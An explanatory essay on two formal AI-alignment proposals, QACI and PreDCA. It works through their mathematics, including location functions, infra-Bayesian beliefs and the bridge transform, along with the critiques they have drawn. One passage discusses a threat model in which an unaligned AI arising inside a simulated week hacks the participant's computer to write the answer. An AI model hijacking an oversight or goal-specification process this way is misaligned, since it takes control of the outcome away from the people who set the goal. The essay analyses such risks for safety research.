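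Leake proposed a branching network of queries in place of a single chain. At each step several Cindys work on the problem, and each Cindy at the next step reads all their answers and ignores any that are missing or garbled. With three independent Cindys at each of 52,000 steps, the chance that all three ever fail at the same step is about one in 20 million. The first query has no backup, but it lasts only one week. If its answer doesn't parse as mathematics of the right type, Leake's definition uses the next most heavily weighted answer that does.

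But the failures aren't really independent. Every query starts from the same Monday, so if Cindy always goes out for lunch at noon and a truck is going to run a red light on her street at noon, all three Cindys are in danger. The designers can reduce this risk by keeping her indoors. They can also watch the real week and choose a different week if something goes wrong.

Coercion is harder to deal with. An intruder who knew about the scheme could threaten Cindy and dictate a scoring function, and the result would look just like an honest answer. Extra Cindys would help if the intruder turned up in only a few versions of the week, but not if he had planned his visit before Monday. Leake answered the worry that the AI might manipulate Cindy, but her 2023 explanation doesn't discuss threats from other people. Guards and secrecy would help.

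She did discuss another intruder, an unaligned AI that somebody launches during a counterfactual week. Small changes in what Cindy does can have large effects elsewhere, so somebody might build such an AI in one of millions of versions of the week. The AI could work out where it was, take over Cindy's computer and write the answer itself. When a reader raised this in February 2023, Leake replied that she had to hope it wouldn't happen, and that having Cindys check one another's work probably wouldn't help because the AI could hack them too. Later that year she listed it among the problems that still needed work.

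Every version of the week starts from the same Monday, so if nobody is close to building a dangerous AI on that day, hardly any version will contain one. This favours keeping Cindy's week short and recording it early, which is possible because the interval has to come before the QACI AI's launch but could come years before. The reader who raised the danger of other AIs thought that putting the whole alignment community in the interval for six months was more likely to work than using one person for a few hours, but that it would make other problems worse. More people and more time would, for example, increase the chance of an accident or of another AI appearing.

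The Cindys may also matter morally. If the AI predicts Cindy in enough detail, the simulated Cindy might be conscious, and her simulation would end after a week. Leake said she wouldn't much mind this if she were the user, given the stakes. She also noted that somebody could recompute the simulated people later and let them live on. The AI may not need detailed simulations, since rough guesses might be enough.

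### Mistakes in the notes

Adding more Cindys protects against accidents but not against errors that Cindy finds convincing. Suppose that in week 40 she writes a clever but mistaken argument that animals can't suffer. Cindy in week 41 has the same blind spots, so she will probably accept it, and so will a thousand other Cindys who read it. By week 400 it may be a premise that nobody examines. Leake conceded in 2023 that strange ideas could take over the network in this way. Her only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. Cindy could start some branches without any notes and see whether they reach the same conclusion. This would catch errors that depend on a particular line of thought, but not those she makes every time.

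*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a later proposal, relies on training a faithful imitation of one person. It has a different problem with drift, because the imitation would tend to diverge from that person over time.

Everything that one Cindy passes to the next has to fit in the question file, which has a fixed length. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters, but at 250 words a minute for forty hours, Cindy could read only about 3.6 million of them, or less than 0.4% of the file. She would therefore have to spend much of her time writing summaries and indexes for her successors. Leake suggested that the file could also contain software that each Cindy improves and the next one runs, so they wouldn't have to rely on reading alone. In the rough sketch, Cindy can also return a function, and the definition then supplies it with further data, including data too long to fit in the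 question.

Cindy may still be unable to solve the problem. Some things take a person more than a week to understand, however good the notes are, and a Cindy who starts again every week never becomes an expert in anything she didn't already know. One reader argued in defence that, with unlimited attempts, some Cindy would eventually find a solution if the problem is within human ability. But another Cindy would also have to recognize that solution.

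### One person for everyone

Even if every query works as intended, the result is what Cindy would conclude, and everyone else has to accept it. In an online discussion of QACI, one critic cited Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder convicted of fraud. The critic said that they either had bad values or had good values and made terrible mistakes, and asked how QACI would rule out both possibilities.

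A defender of the scheme was 60% confident that nearly everyone would arrive at the same values if they were rational enough. He added that Cindy would likely be an alignment researcher, and that alignment researchers tend to be altruistic. The critic replied that people could have said the same about Bankman-Fried before his exchange collapsed. He also thought that a person's values might depend on their situation, so someone who behaves well in ordinary life might not behave well with control of the universe. Cindy has that control as soon as she opens a readable question. The critic would have preferred to point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust.

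Leake's proposal allows for this. Her first version included an option with many intervals and many different people, who might talk to one another. Cindy could also use her answer to hand the decision to a fair process that involves everyone, as Leake expected a reasonable person to do. But the formula doesn't require her to, so other people's protection depends on whom the designers choose. Using many people reduces that dependence, but then somebody has to decide how to combine conflicting answers.

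## How QACI locates a piece of data in a mathematical universe

The value of *Q*(*x*) depends on what Cindy would have saved if her question file had contained *x*. To express this in mathematics, Leake and Persson have to define "her question file" without words such as "file" or "Cindy". They do this by describing every universe a computer could run and searching all of them for the file's bits. They call a string of bits that they search for this way a blob.

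*QACI*, an earlier post on the same problem, describes the required result as a list of weighted guesses about where the blob is. One guess might give a 40% chance that the blob is in a certain place, and include a way to replace it with a different blob. Another might give a 25% chance to a different place. In the formalization, a function called Loc produces this list, and everything else in the definition depends on it.

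### Sums of weighted possibilities

A distribution, as Leake and Persson use the word, gives each possibility a mass between 0 and 1, and the masses may add up to less than 1. A small total across all the guesses about a blob's location means that the blob is hard to find in that universe.

They write their sums in a notation of their own, called constrained mass. It means: go through every combination of values that meets the stated conditions, multiply a chosen quantity by the masses of those values, and add up the results. In their example, *x* is 1, 2 or 3, with masses 1/10, 2/10 and 3/10. A function *f* is either "take the smaller" or "take the larger", with a mass of 1/2 each. The condition is that *x* is odd, and the quantity is *f*(*x*, 2). Four combinations meet the condition:

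- *x* = 1, smaller: 1/10 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/20
- *x* = 1, larger: 1/10 × 1/2 × 2 = 2/20
- *x* = 3, smaller: 3/10 × 1/2 × 2 = 6/20
- *x* = 3, larger: 3/10 × 1/2 × 3 = 9/20

The total is 18/20, or 0.9. The masses of 1 and 3 add up to only 0.4, so an ordinary average over the same cases would divide the total by 0.4 and give 2.25.

### A weighting over universes

A world-state is a complete description of a universe at one moment. The formalization needs a distribution over initial world-states and a rule that gives every world-state a distribution over its possible futures. Each initial world-state, called *α*, also contains the laws by which its universe develops. *F*(*ω*₁, *ω*₂) is the mass that the rule gives to the world-state *ω*₂ among the futures of *ω*₁.

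Leake and Persson sketch one way to fill this in, using a universal quantum Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and a universal one can run any program written on its tape at the start. The quantum version can also be in many states at once. Each initial tape is a hypothesis about which universe is real. If a quantum computer could run our physics, some initial tape holds a program that does so.

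The sketch weights each tape by treating it as a binary number *N* with a mass proportional to 1/(*N* + 1)². An extra digit roughly doubles *N* and so divides the mass by about four. A 23-digit tape therefore has about 1/64 the mass of a 20-digit one.

Later moments also get less mass, in proportion to 1/(*n* + 1)² for step *n*. Leake rejected the simpler rule of halving the mass at every step, which would give step 1,000 a mass of about 10^−301 instead of roughly one in a million. She regards anything exponentially unlikely as effectively non-existent, so halving would effectively rule out our own late moment of history. She had no deep reason for choosing the square over some other power, saying that "at some point you just have to pick something". One reader found it odd to connect how real something is with how long it takes to compute.

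Our physics seems to use continuous quantities, which no such machine can store exactly. Leake proposes computing one step of the universe with one binary digit of precision, then two steps with two digits, and so on. The computation eventually covers any finite stretch of history accurately enough that nobody living in it could detect the error.

### Taking one blob out and putting another in

Leake explains the next step with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Suppose a computer built from these cells has the blob *b* in its memory. A program *f* takes the whole grid and returns *b* and a string *τ* (tau) that should describe everything else. Given *b* and *τ*, a second program *g* should rebuild the original grid. Given another blob *b′* and the same *τ*, *g* should build a grid that is the same except that the computer's memory contains *b′*.

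The pair must pass a test in which applying *f* to *g*(*b″*, *τ*) returns *b″* and *τ* for every blob *b″* of the same length as *b*. This rules out an *f* that returns *b* whatever it receives, but it doesn't force *τ* to be complete. For example, *f* could throw away everything except the blob, and *g* could put every blob into the same invented world. Leake noticed that the test left *f* and *g* a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much", so she added a further factor.

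A pair that passes the test defines a location, *γ*, which is *g* with *τ* filled in. *γ* takes any blob and returns the world-state that contains that blob in place of *b*.

### The location function

For a blob of *n* bits, Loc gives each location *γ* the mass

Loc(*γ*) = Σ *K*(*f*, *g*) × *δ*(*ω*) × 2^−*n* × SimilarPasts(*ω*, *g*(*b′*, *τ*)) / [*R*(*g*) + *R*(*f*)]

The sum runs over the pairs *f*, *g* that produce *γ*, the world-states *ω* in which *f* finds *b*, and all 2^*n* possible blobs *b′*. The factor 2^−*n* turns the sum over *b′* into an average. Loc searches a distribution *δ*, such as the futures of some earlier moment. For each pair, it counts only the world-states where *δ* is highest, which should be the earliest ones.

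*K* is a simplicity prior over pairs of programs, and it gives more weight to an *f* that finds the blob's bits in the world than to one that contains them. An *f* that contained Cindy's file would be at least eight billion bits long, while one that locates it on her computer can be far shorter. *K* treats *f* and *g* as one object, so information they share counts only once. Several searches can also share a string of background information, *ξ* (xi), such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop. Each search then has to add only a date and a range of memory.

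SimilarPasts measures how much history the real world and the altered one have in common:

SimilarPasts(*ω*, *ω′*) = Σ *F*(*α*, *ω*₁) × *F*(*ω*₁, *ω*) × *F*(*ω*₁, *ω′*)

This sum runs over earlier world-states *ω*₁ and is large when both worlds are likely futures of the same past. The sum is small for a *g* that builds an invented world, because no moment in the real past leads to that world.

*R* is the number of steps a program takes, here the steps *g* takes to build the altered world plus those *f* takes to read it again. Doubling the total halves the location's mass, which is a mild penalty compared with the one for program length. Under the definition of *K* that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of program divides the mass by about four, so a pair that runs a thousand times slower loses about as much mass as one that is five bits longer.

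A tiny universe, invented for illustration, shows how the factors combine. It has four bits: two for a clock, one for a lamp and one for a file. At time 0 the lamp is off and the file holds 0. Nothing happens at time 1. At time 2 a coin toss sets the lamp, at time 3 another sets the file, and then the universe ends. Every later time gets an equal share of the future's mass, so from time 0 the single state at time 1 has a mass of 1/3, each of the two states at time 2 has 1/6, and each of the four at time 3 has 1/12.

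The blob is the single bit 1, and *ω* is the state at time 3 in which the file holds 1 and the lamp is off. Another state at time 3 with the same lamp setting shares two earlier moments with *ω*. The moment at time 1 contributes 1/3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/192, and the one at time 2 contributes 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8/192, for a total of 9/192. A state at time 3 with a different lamp setting shares only the moment at time 1 with *ω*, so the total is 1/192.

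Both of the following pairs of programs pass the test. In pair A, *τ* records the clock and the lamp, so replacing the 1 in the file with a 0 changes only the file. In pair B, *τ* records the clock and whether the lamp and the file match. They don't match in *ω*, so when pair B replaces the 1 with a 0, it also has to turn the lamp on.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity, *K* | 1/8 | 1/16 |
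| Mass of the world-state, *δ*(*ω*) | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Shared past, averaged over both blobs | 9/192 | 5/192 |
| Running time | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| Loc | 1/8,192 | 1/36,864 |

Pair A gets 4.5 times as much mass as pair B, or about 82% of the total. Loc still gives pair B the other 18%, even though pair B changes something that nobody meant to change. If pair B were much simpler, with a *K* of 1/2, it would get 64% and pair A 36%.

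### From a location to a score

The query function takes a location of the question file and a counterfactual question *q′*. It uses the location to build the world that contains *q′*, then runs Loc over that world's futures to look for each possible answer. An answer's mass is the sum of the masses of all its locations. Each answer also includes a signature that ties it to *q′*. Leake and Persson set the signature's length at 2^31 bits for now. The answer file must be as long as the question file, so if each is a gigabyte, the signature takes up about 27% of the answer file.

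The next function evaluates each answer as a mathematical expression. The text "1+2" evaluates to 3, while "hello" evaluates to nothing and is discarded. The function also passes the universe *α* and the location of the question file to Cindy's expression, so that any further queries she writes can reuse them. Leake worried that errors would accumulate if every query had to find the question file again. If each search had the 82% chance of success from pair A, ten independent searches would all succeed only about 13% of the time. Reusing the location avoids repeated searches for the question file, but each query still has to find its own answer.

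Score, the action-scoring function that the AI finally receives, combines the results from every hypothesis. A hypothesis consists of a universe, some background information *ξ*, and locations for the question file and for two long strings of observations that help to identify our world. Its weight is the product of the masses of these parts. If the combining rule is a weighted average, then for each action *a*,

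Score(*a*) = Σ (weight of the hypothesis) × (average score of *a* under that hypothesis's answers)

Before combining the hypotheses, the formula rescales the answers under each one so that their masses add up to 1. Suppose two hypotheses about the question's location have equal weight, but the answers have a total mass of 0.001 under one and 0.1 under the other. Without rescaling, the second would count a hundred times as much because its answers are easier to find. Leake and Persson want Cindy to be able to do complicated things without losing influence, so in their formula the search for the question determines how much each hypothesis counts.

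### What the formalization leaves open

Several parts of the definition are names for things that somebody still has to supply:

- The hash function that produces signatures. Leake and Persson require that the AI can't compute it but people outside the AI can, that it takes longer to compute than a correct *f* and *g* could afford to run, and that it rarely gives the same result for two inputs.
- The rule for combining scoring functions. They offer a weighted average, or a method called Rose bargaining that is meant to make threats less profitable, and mark both with a symbol meaning "maybe".
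- The formal language for Cindy's answers.
- The simplicity prior and the model of physics, for which they give only possible definitions.
- The AI itself, which appears as a function that takes a scoring function and returns an action.

The running-time requirement on the hash function is hard to meet because a correct *f* has to write out *τ*, which describes the rest of the universe, so *f* needs at least as many steps as that description has bits. People couldn't compute an ordinary hash function that takes that long. Leake and Persson's example of a function that needs a quantum computer might still work, because an ordinary program could take exponentially longer to compute it.

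Cindy's answers may refer to the values of other answers, so the language has to be able to describe its own evaluation, which can lead to paradoxes. Suppose she replied to a question with "0 if the value of my answer to this question is 1, and otherwise 1". If the value is 1, it should be 0, and if it is 0 or the answer has no value, it should be 1. Designers can avoid such paradoxes, for instance by letting each answer refer only to answers at a lower level, but they have to choose a restriction and make sure that Cindy can still do what she needs to.

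The sketch of physics contains what looks like a mistake. Its formula for the mass of *ω*₂ among the futures of *ω*₁ is

*F*(*ω*₁, *ω*₂) = *c* × Σ *w*(*n*₁) × *w*(*n*₂) × *s*(*n*₁, *ω*₁) × *s*(*n*₁ + *n*₂, *ω*₂)

Here *c* is a constant, *w* is the weight that falls with the square of the number of steps, and *s*(*n*, *ω*) is the quantum probability of finding the universe in state *ω* after *n* steps. Both probabilities use steps counted from the start of the universe, so *ω*₂ qualifies as a future of *ω*₁ whenever it tends to come later, even if its history never passed through *ω*₁. In the four-bit universe, the worlds with the lamp on would qualify as futures of the moment when the lamp turned out to be off, and pair B would not be penalized for switching the lamp. Counting the last *n*₂ steps from *ω*₁ would probably fix this. Leake wrote that she wasn't very confident in this part and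 hoped someone who understood physics better would look at it.

### Finding the wrong copy

Even with all of these parts in place, nothing guarantees that the pairs with the most mass pick out the file that Cindy reads.

The length of the file gives accidental matches very little weight. Suppose *f* reads a gigabyte of holiday video and flips every bit that differs from the question file. With a matching *g*, it passes the test, but *f* has to contain a list of flips as long as the file. The pair's weight therefore falls by a factor of about four for each of the eight billion bits, and any pair that finds a real copy of the file will outweigh it.

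But there may be several real copies. The computer holds the random data in working memory before writing it to disk, and a backup program may copy it again later. A pair that reads the backup is perhaps only slightly more complicated than one that reads the original. If that pair puts a question into the backup, Cindy still sees noise on her screen and has no question to answer.

The video trick also causes a problem if there is no answer to find. *K* never gives any pair a mass of zero, so some extremely complicated pairs will extract a spurious answer from unrelated data. Normally a real answer outweighs them. If Cindy saves nothing, only the spurious answers remain, and the rescaling raises their total mass to 1. A hypothesis that leads only to gibberish then counts as much as an equally weighted one that leads to her considered opinion.

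Leake calls such accidents naive mislocations, to distinguish them from those an adversary arranges. She hopes the naive ones will behave like noise, so that the correct locations outweigh them in the average. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* relied on the same hope for an earlier version of Loc, and listed too much garbage as one way the plan could fail.

Whether the hope is reasonable depends on whether the errors favour the same output. Suppose the correct locations have 60% of the weight, and Cindy's function gives a textbook 0.9 and a strange program 0.5. If the other 40% belongs to a single wrong function that gives the textbook 0 and the program 1, the textbook's total is 0.54 and the program's is 0.70, so the AI outputs the program. If the 40% is spread evenly over forty functions that each favour a different output, the program's total is only 0.31, so the AI outputs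 the textbook. Random garbage is probably spread out like this, but a systematic error, such as always reading the backup, may not be.

### Building the wrong week

Loc might also find the right file but produce the wrong counterfactual world. The simplest *g* changes only the bits on Cindy's disk. If *ω* is a moment after she opened the file, she will remember seeing noise and may conclude that someone is playing a trick on her. Even if she hasn't opened it, the computer's memory may still contain traces of the original data.

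A *g* that also corrects these traces produces a more natural counterfactual. SimilarPasts gives it more weight than the crude version, because hardly any history leads to a computer whose disk and memory don't match in this way. But it is a longer program, so *K* gives it less weight. Leake and Persson don't estimate which effect is stronger.

SimilarPasts is also an average over all possible blobs, and almost every string of eight billion bits is noise. Suppose *g* works perfectly for noise but empties Cindy's office whenever the blob begins with an English word. Its average shared past would hardly change, even though it fails on every question anybody would ask. It would be penalized only for the few extra lines of program that the exception needs. An average that gave readable blobs more weight would test *g* in the cases that matter.

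In a deterministic universe, each moment leads to only one state at each later time, so no real history leads to a file with different contents. SimilarPasts is then zero for every blob except the original, and the formula can't distinguish good counterfactuals from bad ones. QACI therefore needs a universe in which the file could have had different contents.

*QACI* suggests looking for the counterfactual in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each on its own branch of history. If a quantum process generated Cindy's file, putting in a different question might mean finding the branch where the process produced that question by chance. The counterfactual Cindy would then be as real as the one in our branch. This is a reason to generate the file with quantum hardware instead of an ordinary program, whose output depends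 only on the number it starts from.

Such a branch is extremely rare, since chance would produce a particular file only once in 2^(8 billion) attempts. In nearly all the branches where the file contains a readable question, somebody typed it in. *g* should avoid those branches because it keeps *τ* fixed and *τ* contains no sign of anybody typing, but this doesn't hold for a pair with an incomplete *τ*.

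### Guessing a score that nobody can compute

Score contains infinite sums over programs and universes, so no computer could calculate it exactly. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* raises a physical version of this objection to both QACI and PreDCA. A computer inside the universe cannot hold a simulation of the whole universe. Approximate simulations also go wrong, because in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, a tiny initial error soon becomes a large one. The post recommends a formalism that can start from a limited patch of space and time and work outwards.

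Leake gave two answers in the comments. One was that the part of the universe that could have affected us is much smaller than the part we can still affect, so a quantum computer built in the larger part might be able to simulate the smaller one. She acknowledged that finding the right initial state might take exponentially long. This doesn't help QACI much anyway, because the first AI has to produce its output long before anybody could build such a computer.

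Her other answer repeated the argument from her example of the boy and the pope's uncle, that the AI can make sensible guesses without a simulation and improve them as it learns more. The critic accepted that chaos doesn't break the formalism in the way the post claimed, but still doubted that any computer would ever know, to five decimal places, the air temperature over a certain spot in the ocean when the apple hit Newton's head. QACI doesn't seem to need such precision, because Score already averages over many possible answers and the AI only has to find which actions score higher than others.

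*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that a superintelligent AI will form an accurate picture of human values whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to point to them. On this account, if QACI works, the AI will soon realize that the formula mostly amounts to what people value, and will pursue that without tracing the history of the universe. If QACI doesn't work, the AI will realize that too, but will still maximize whatever the formula does point to.

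These replies deal with the objection that Score is uncomputable, but the example of the boy covers only half of what the AI has to guess. The AI needs to know what Cindy would write, which it can learn from how people behave. Researchers could test its predictions by giving volunteers real questions for a week and comparing their answers with what the AI predicted.

The AI also needs to know which locations have the most mass, which depends on the set of all programs and all computable universes. It can't learn this by observing people, and no experiment shows whether a guess was right. Better guesses aren't necessarily safer. If most of the mass belongs to locations that Leake and Persson didn't intend, an AI that guesses poorly might assume that the formula refers to Cindy and do roughly what she wants, while one that guesses very well would discover that it refers to something else.

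Leake treats pointing the formula at the right thing and estimating its value as separate problems, and thinks researchers should work on each while assuming they can solve the other. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the reply about guessing doesn't answer the objections about wrong copies and wrong weeks.

The AI may also cause problems while it is still learning to guess. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked how an AI that doesn't yet fully understand its goal could avoid a catastrophic mistake and still be confident enough to do anything useful. Another pointed out that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess correctly about how to design nanotechnology. Its developers would then have a dangerous system before they knew whether its guesses about Score were any good.

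## How PreDCA decides which programs the universe runs

PreDCA searches a mathematical universe for a person, rather than for a file as QACI does. Kosoy treats a person as a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. A complete physical description of the world doesn't list the programs running in it, just as a list of the atoms in a laptop doesn't include the laptop's calculations. The AI therefore has to work out which programs are running before it can work out which one is its user. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a definition of what it means for the universe to run a program.

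### Beliefs judged by their worst case

Unlike a Bayesian agent, which gives each possibility a single probability, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions. It scores each option using the distribution in the set that is worst for that option.

Suppose Fred is again choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond worth 1 to him. He knows only that the probability of its being in box A is between 0.4 and 0.9. Somebody offers him a payment worth 0.5 to leave both boxes alone. Box A has an expected utility of 0.4 in its worst case, and box B has 0.1 in its own, so he takes the payment. If he had averaged over the range, he would have got 0.65 for box A and opened it.

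Fred's caution guarantees that he can expect at least his worst-case figure, as long as the true probability is somewhere in his range. Kosoy told the podcast host Daniel Filan that an agent that averages loses this guarantee, because a Bayesian agent generally has one only if the truth matches something in its prior. A gap in the prior can also spoil beliefs about matters that the prior covers well.

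For example, suppose a machine prints digits. In even positions the digit is 1 four times out of five, and in odd positions it is always 0. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. One has the right odds for the even positions but treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses. The other treats the even positions as fair coin tosses but gives 0 a probability of 0.9 in the odd ones. After a typical ten digits, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by 0.9⁵ to 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about seven to one, and the ratio keeps growing. The agent ends up wrong about the even positions, although it started with a hypothesis that was right about them. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis about the even positions alone. This hypothesis consists of every distribution in which those digits have the right odds, with no restriction on the digits in odd positions.

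*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents infra-Bayesianism as a response to cases like this, in which an agent's initial hypotheses don't or can't include the true environment. An agent inside the universe is always in this situation, because it can't contain a complete description of something larger than itself.

### Describing the world from no particular place

AIXI's hypotheses have to predict AIXI's observations. The laws of physics don't do this by themselves, because they describe things like particles and fields, not the pixels of a camera. Each hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule, which translates the physical state of the world into what the agent sees. A bridge rule has to single out one camera in the universe and specify how to read it, so it may well be longer than the laws of physics.

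In Kosoy's example of this problem, somebody throws a towel over the camera. AIXI has never seen every pixel go black, so it has no evidence against the hypothesis that physics is normal until that happens and that electromagnetism then changes strength. The exception is short when described in terms of pixels. If it adds ten bits (an invented figure), the hypothesis gets about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would give it far less, because a camera is a very complicated arrangement of particles, and the laws of physics would have to describe that arrangement to include the exception.

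AIXI also has trouble with theories about its own origins. Evolution gains support from explaining why we exist, but an agent that defines everything in terms of its own experience takes its existence for granted, so a theory gains no support by explaining it.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and program outputs. Each physical state *x* is a whole history of the universe. Hypotheses can describe these histories in different vocabularies, such as atoms, quantum fields or cells in the Game of Life. Each assignment of outputs *y* gives an output for every program the agent considers, even programs that never halt and so have none. This is harmless because nothing the agent could observe would contradict the outputs *y* gives those programs. Formally, the hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs (*y*, *x*).

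The agent needs a joint belief about mathematical facts and the physical world because the two are connected. For example, before a computer tests whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, an agent may not know the answer or what will appear on the screen, but it can know that the screen will show "prime" only if the number is prime.

A camera can appear in such a hypothesis only as another physical object, so the hypothesis needs no bridge rule. The agent still has to connect the hypothesis to what it sees, which it does by looking for its own program. This requires a test of whether a program is running.

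### The bridge transform

The test is whether the physical world would look different if the program's output had been different. When the computer is switched on, the screen shows "prime" if the answer for 13,872,901,381 is "yes" and something else if it is "no", so the universe runs the program. If the computer is switched off and nobody has ever tested the number, the world looks the same either way, so the agent has no reason to think the program is running.

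The agent can suppose that a number is prime even when it isn't, because it doesn't know the answer and its set includes distributions for each possibility. It compares the physical worlds described by the distributions in which the output is "yes" with those described by the distributions in which it is "no". This test depends on the infra-Bayesian set. Kosoy found that with a single probability distribution the test fails, and more or less every program counts as running. A program also counts as running if the agent already knows its output for certain, so the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

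The bridge transform carries out this test. It starts with a belief about program outputs and physical states, and adds *α*, the set of output assignments that the physical facts don't rule out. If every assignment in *α* gives a program the same output, that program is running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of 7 × 9. If *α* includes one assignment in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, then nobody has worked out 7 × 9, entered it into a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

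A distribution over all three items belongs to the result if it passes the following check:

1. The true assignment *y* must always be one of those in *α*.
2. Apply any rule that replaces output assignments with others.
3. Delete the probability of every case in which the new assignment isn't in *α*.
4. Ignore *α*. What remains must still fit the original hypothesis.

So if physics leaves an output open, changing that output mustn't produce anything that the original hypothesis excludes.

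A universe with one program and two physical states is small enough to work through by hand. The program outputs 0 or 1, and the universe consists of a lamp that is off or on. The agent has no idea what the output is, but it has these (invented) probabilities for the lamp:

| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

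If the output is 0, the lamp is off with probability 0.8 and on with probability 0.2. Some of this probability may belong to cases in which physics leaves the output open. Those cases must still fit the hypothesis when the output changes to 1, which makes the lamp off with probability 0.3 and on with probability 0.7. They can account for at most 0.3 of the 0.8 for "off" and all of the 0.2 for "on", or 0.5 in total, so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.5. Starting from an output of 1 gives the same answer.

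The result makes intuitive sense because the lamp behaves as if it displayed the program's output half the time and otherwise came on with probability 0.4, regardless of the program. The minimum would have been 0 if the two rows of probabilities had been identical, and 1 if the lamp had always displayed the output.

The agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, before averaging over them. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when the program's output is 1 under one hypothesis, and exactly when it is 0 under another. The program is running under both. But if the agent averages them with equal weight first, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever the output is, and the test doesn't detect the program.

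The same test lets the agent find itself. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with a red room as the input. Suppose the program could output "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If the physical world would differ depending on the output, then the agent is looking at a red room somewhere in that world. Hypotheses on which the agent doesn't exist have almost no influence on its decisions, and a theory that explains its existence gains an advantage, as the theory of evolution does for us. PreDCA also uses the bridge transform to find other programs, but it needs a separate measure to recognize which of them are agents.

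### The two provers

Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that the bridge transform doesn't find the programs that are running. Suppose one program looks for a model of a mathematical theory, which would prove the theory consistent, and another looks for a contradiction in it. If either succeeds, the other can't. A competent AI will know this, so it can't consider a different output for the second program without also changing the first program's output.

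Suppose the universe runs only the first program, and a lamp shows its result. Changing the second program's output changes the first one's, and therefore the lamp, so the second program passes the test even though no computer has ever run it. The test therefore detects whether the physical world contains information about a program's output. Soto thought this problem followed too naturally from the framework for a small change to fix it.

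He gave a more vivid example of the problem in an exchange with Kosoy. Let *P* be a harmless search for a model, and let *Q* simulate a person in a room with a computer that gives them an electric shock if it finds a contradiction. *Q* outputs whether the person screamed. Suppose the AI knows that either *P* will find a model or the computer will find a contradiction within the time limit. *P* then succeeds exactly when the person in *Q* doesn't scream, so running *P* also determines *Q*'s output. But it would be absurd to conclude that running *P* brings a person into existence.

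Kosoy replied that a real person in a room involves many more computations than the one that ends in a scream or silence. The person also reacts to the walls and wonders what the computer is for, for example, and each reaction is an output that the physical world depends on. If only *P* is running, the world contains one bit of information about *Q* and nothing about these reactions, so the bridge transform doesn't find a person. Rearranging *P*'s output can't recover the missing information. Soto accepted this.

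The reply keeps PreDCA from finding people where there are none, but it requires accepting Soto's description of the test. On this theory, saying that a program runs means only that the world contains the information about what it does. A printed table of everything a person would do in every situation would therefore count as that person. Some philosophers would reject that, though nobody could write out such a table.

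Another worry is that the results depend on what the agent knows, as with 2 + 2. Kosoy and Appel suggest in response that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the universe contains a physical record of that fact. But an AI and its user who know different things might still disagree about which programs are running, and PreDCA needs them to care about the same world. Kosoy told Filan that she hoped to prove an agreement theorem for physicalist agents, showing that agents in the same universe can't keep disagreeing merely because they see it from different places.

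### Why the original agent could not dislike a program

A physicalist agent's loss function (like a utility function, except that lower is better) depends on which programs are running and what they output. This suits PreDCA because the AI and the user can have preferences about the same things, even if the AI sees through cameras and the user through eyes.

A loss function of this kind also offers a way to define diamond, a problem Leake's group avoided by pointing at files. The designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, and the agent values any running computation that describes a world with that physics and a lot of diamond. The definition still applies if real physics turns out to be different. The drawback is that simulated diamond counts as much as physical diamond.

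In the original theory, however, the agent could prefer that a program run, but could never prefer that it didn't. The bridge transform can give a minimum probability that a program runs, such as the 0.5 in the lamp universe, but it never gives a maximum below 1. Kosoy argued that any description of the universe might be coarse. Something smaller than quantum fields could be running further programs, so the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running.

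Suppose a program amounts to a person in pain, and the AI can switch off the only computer known to run it. The AI's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the AI leaves the computer on, its loss is 1. If it switches the computer off, the probability that the program still runs somewhere else could be anything from 0 to 1. The AI assumes the worst case, so its expected loss is still 1 and it has no reason to switch the computer off.

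Kosoy and Appel therefore required that running more programs never increase the loss, which they called the monotonicity principle. This has the strange consequence that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and another copy of itself is never bad. Humans don't seem to have such preferences, since most of us can imagine a life or a world worse than nothing.

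They had several ideas about what had gone wrong. Perhaps humans aren't perfect physicalists, because there was no evolutionary pressure to be. Perhaps people who prefer death to torture do so because they can't be sure death is the end, and are betting on something better than the worst case. Or perhaps we should accept the principle, even though it is odd.

They also argued that an AI with monotonic preferences would do nearly what its user wanted in all probable cases. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, but something else would have gone badly wrong by then. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no motive to. They noted, however, that an AI looking for a compromise between Alice and Bob might build a world for each of them, and Alice's might contain things that Bob regards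 as atrocities.

The argument is reasonable about how often such an AI would make mistakes. It is less reassuring about how bad they would be, because an AI that can't count suffering as a loss is missing one of the things people care about most. Any AI that serves more than one person will also have to look for compromises.

### The 2025 revision

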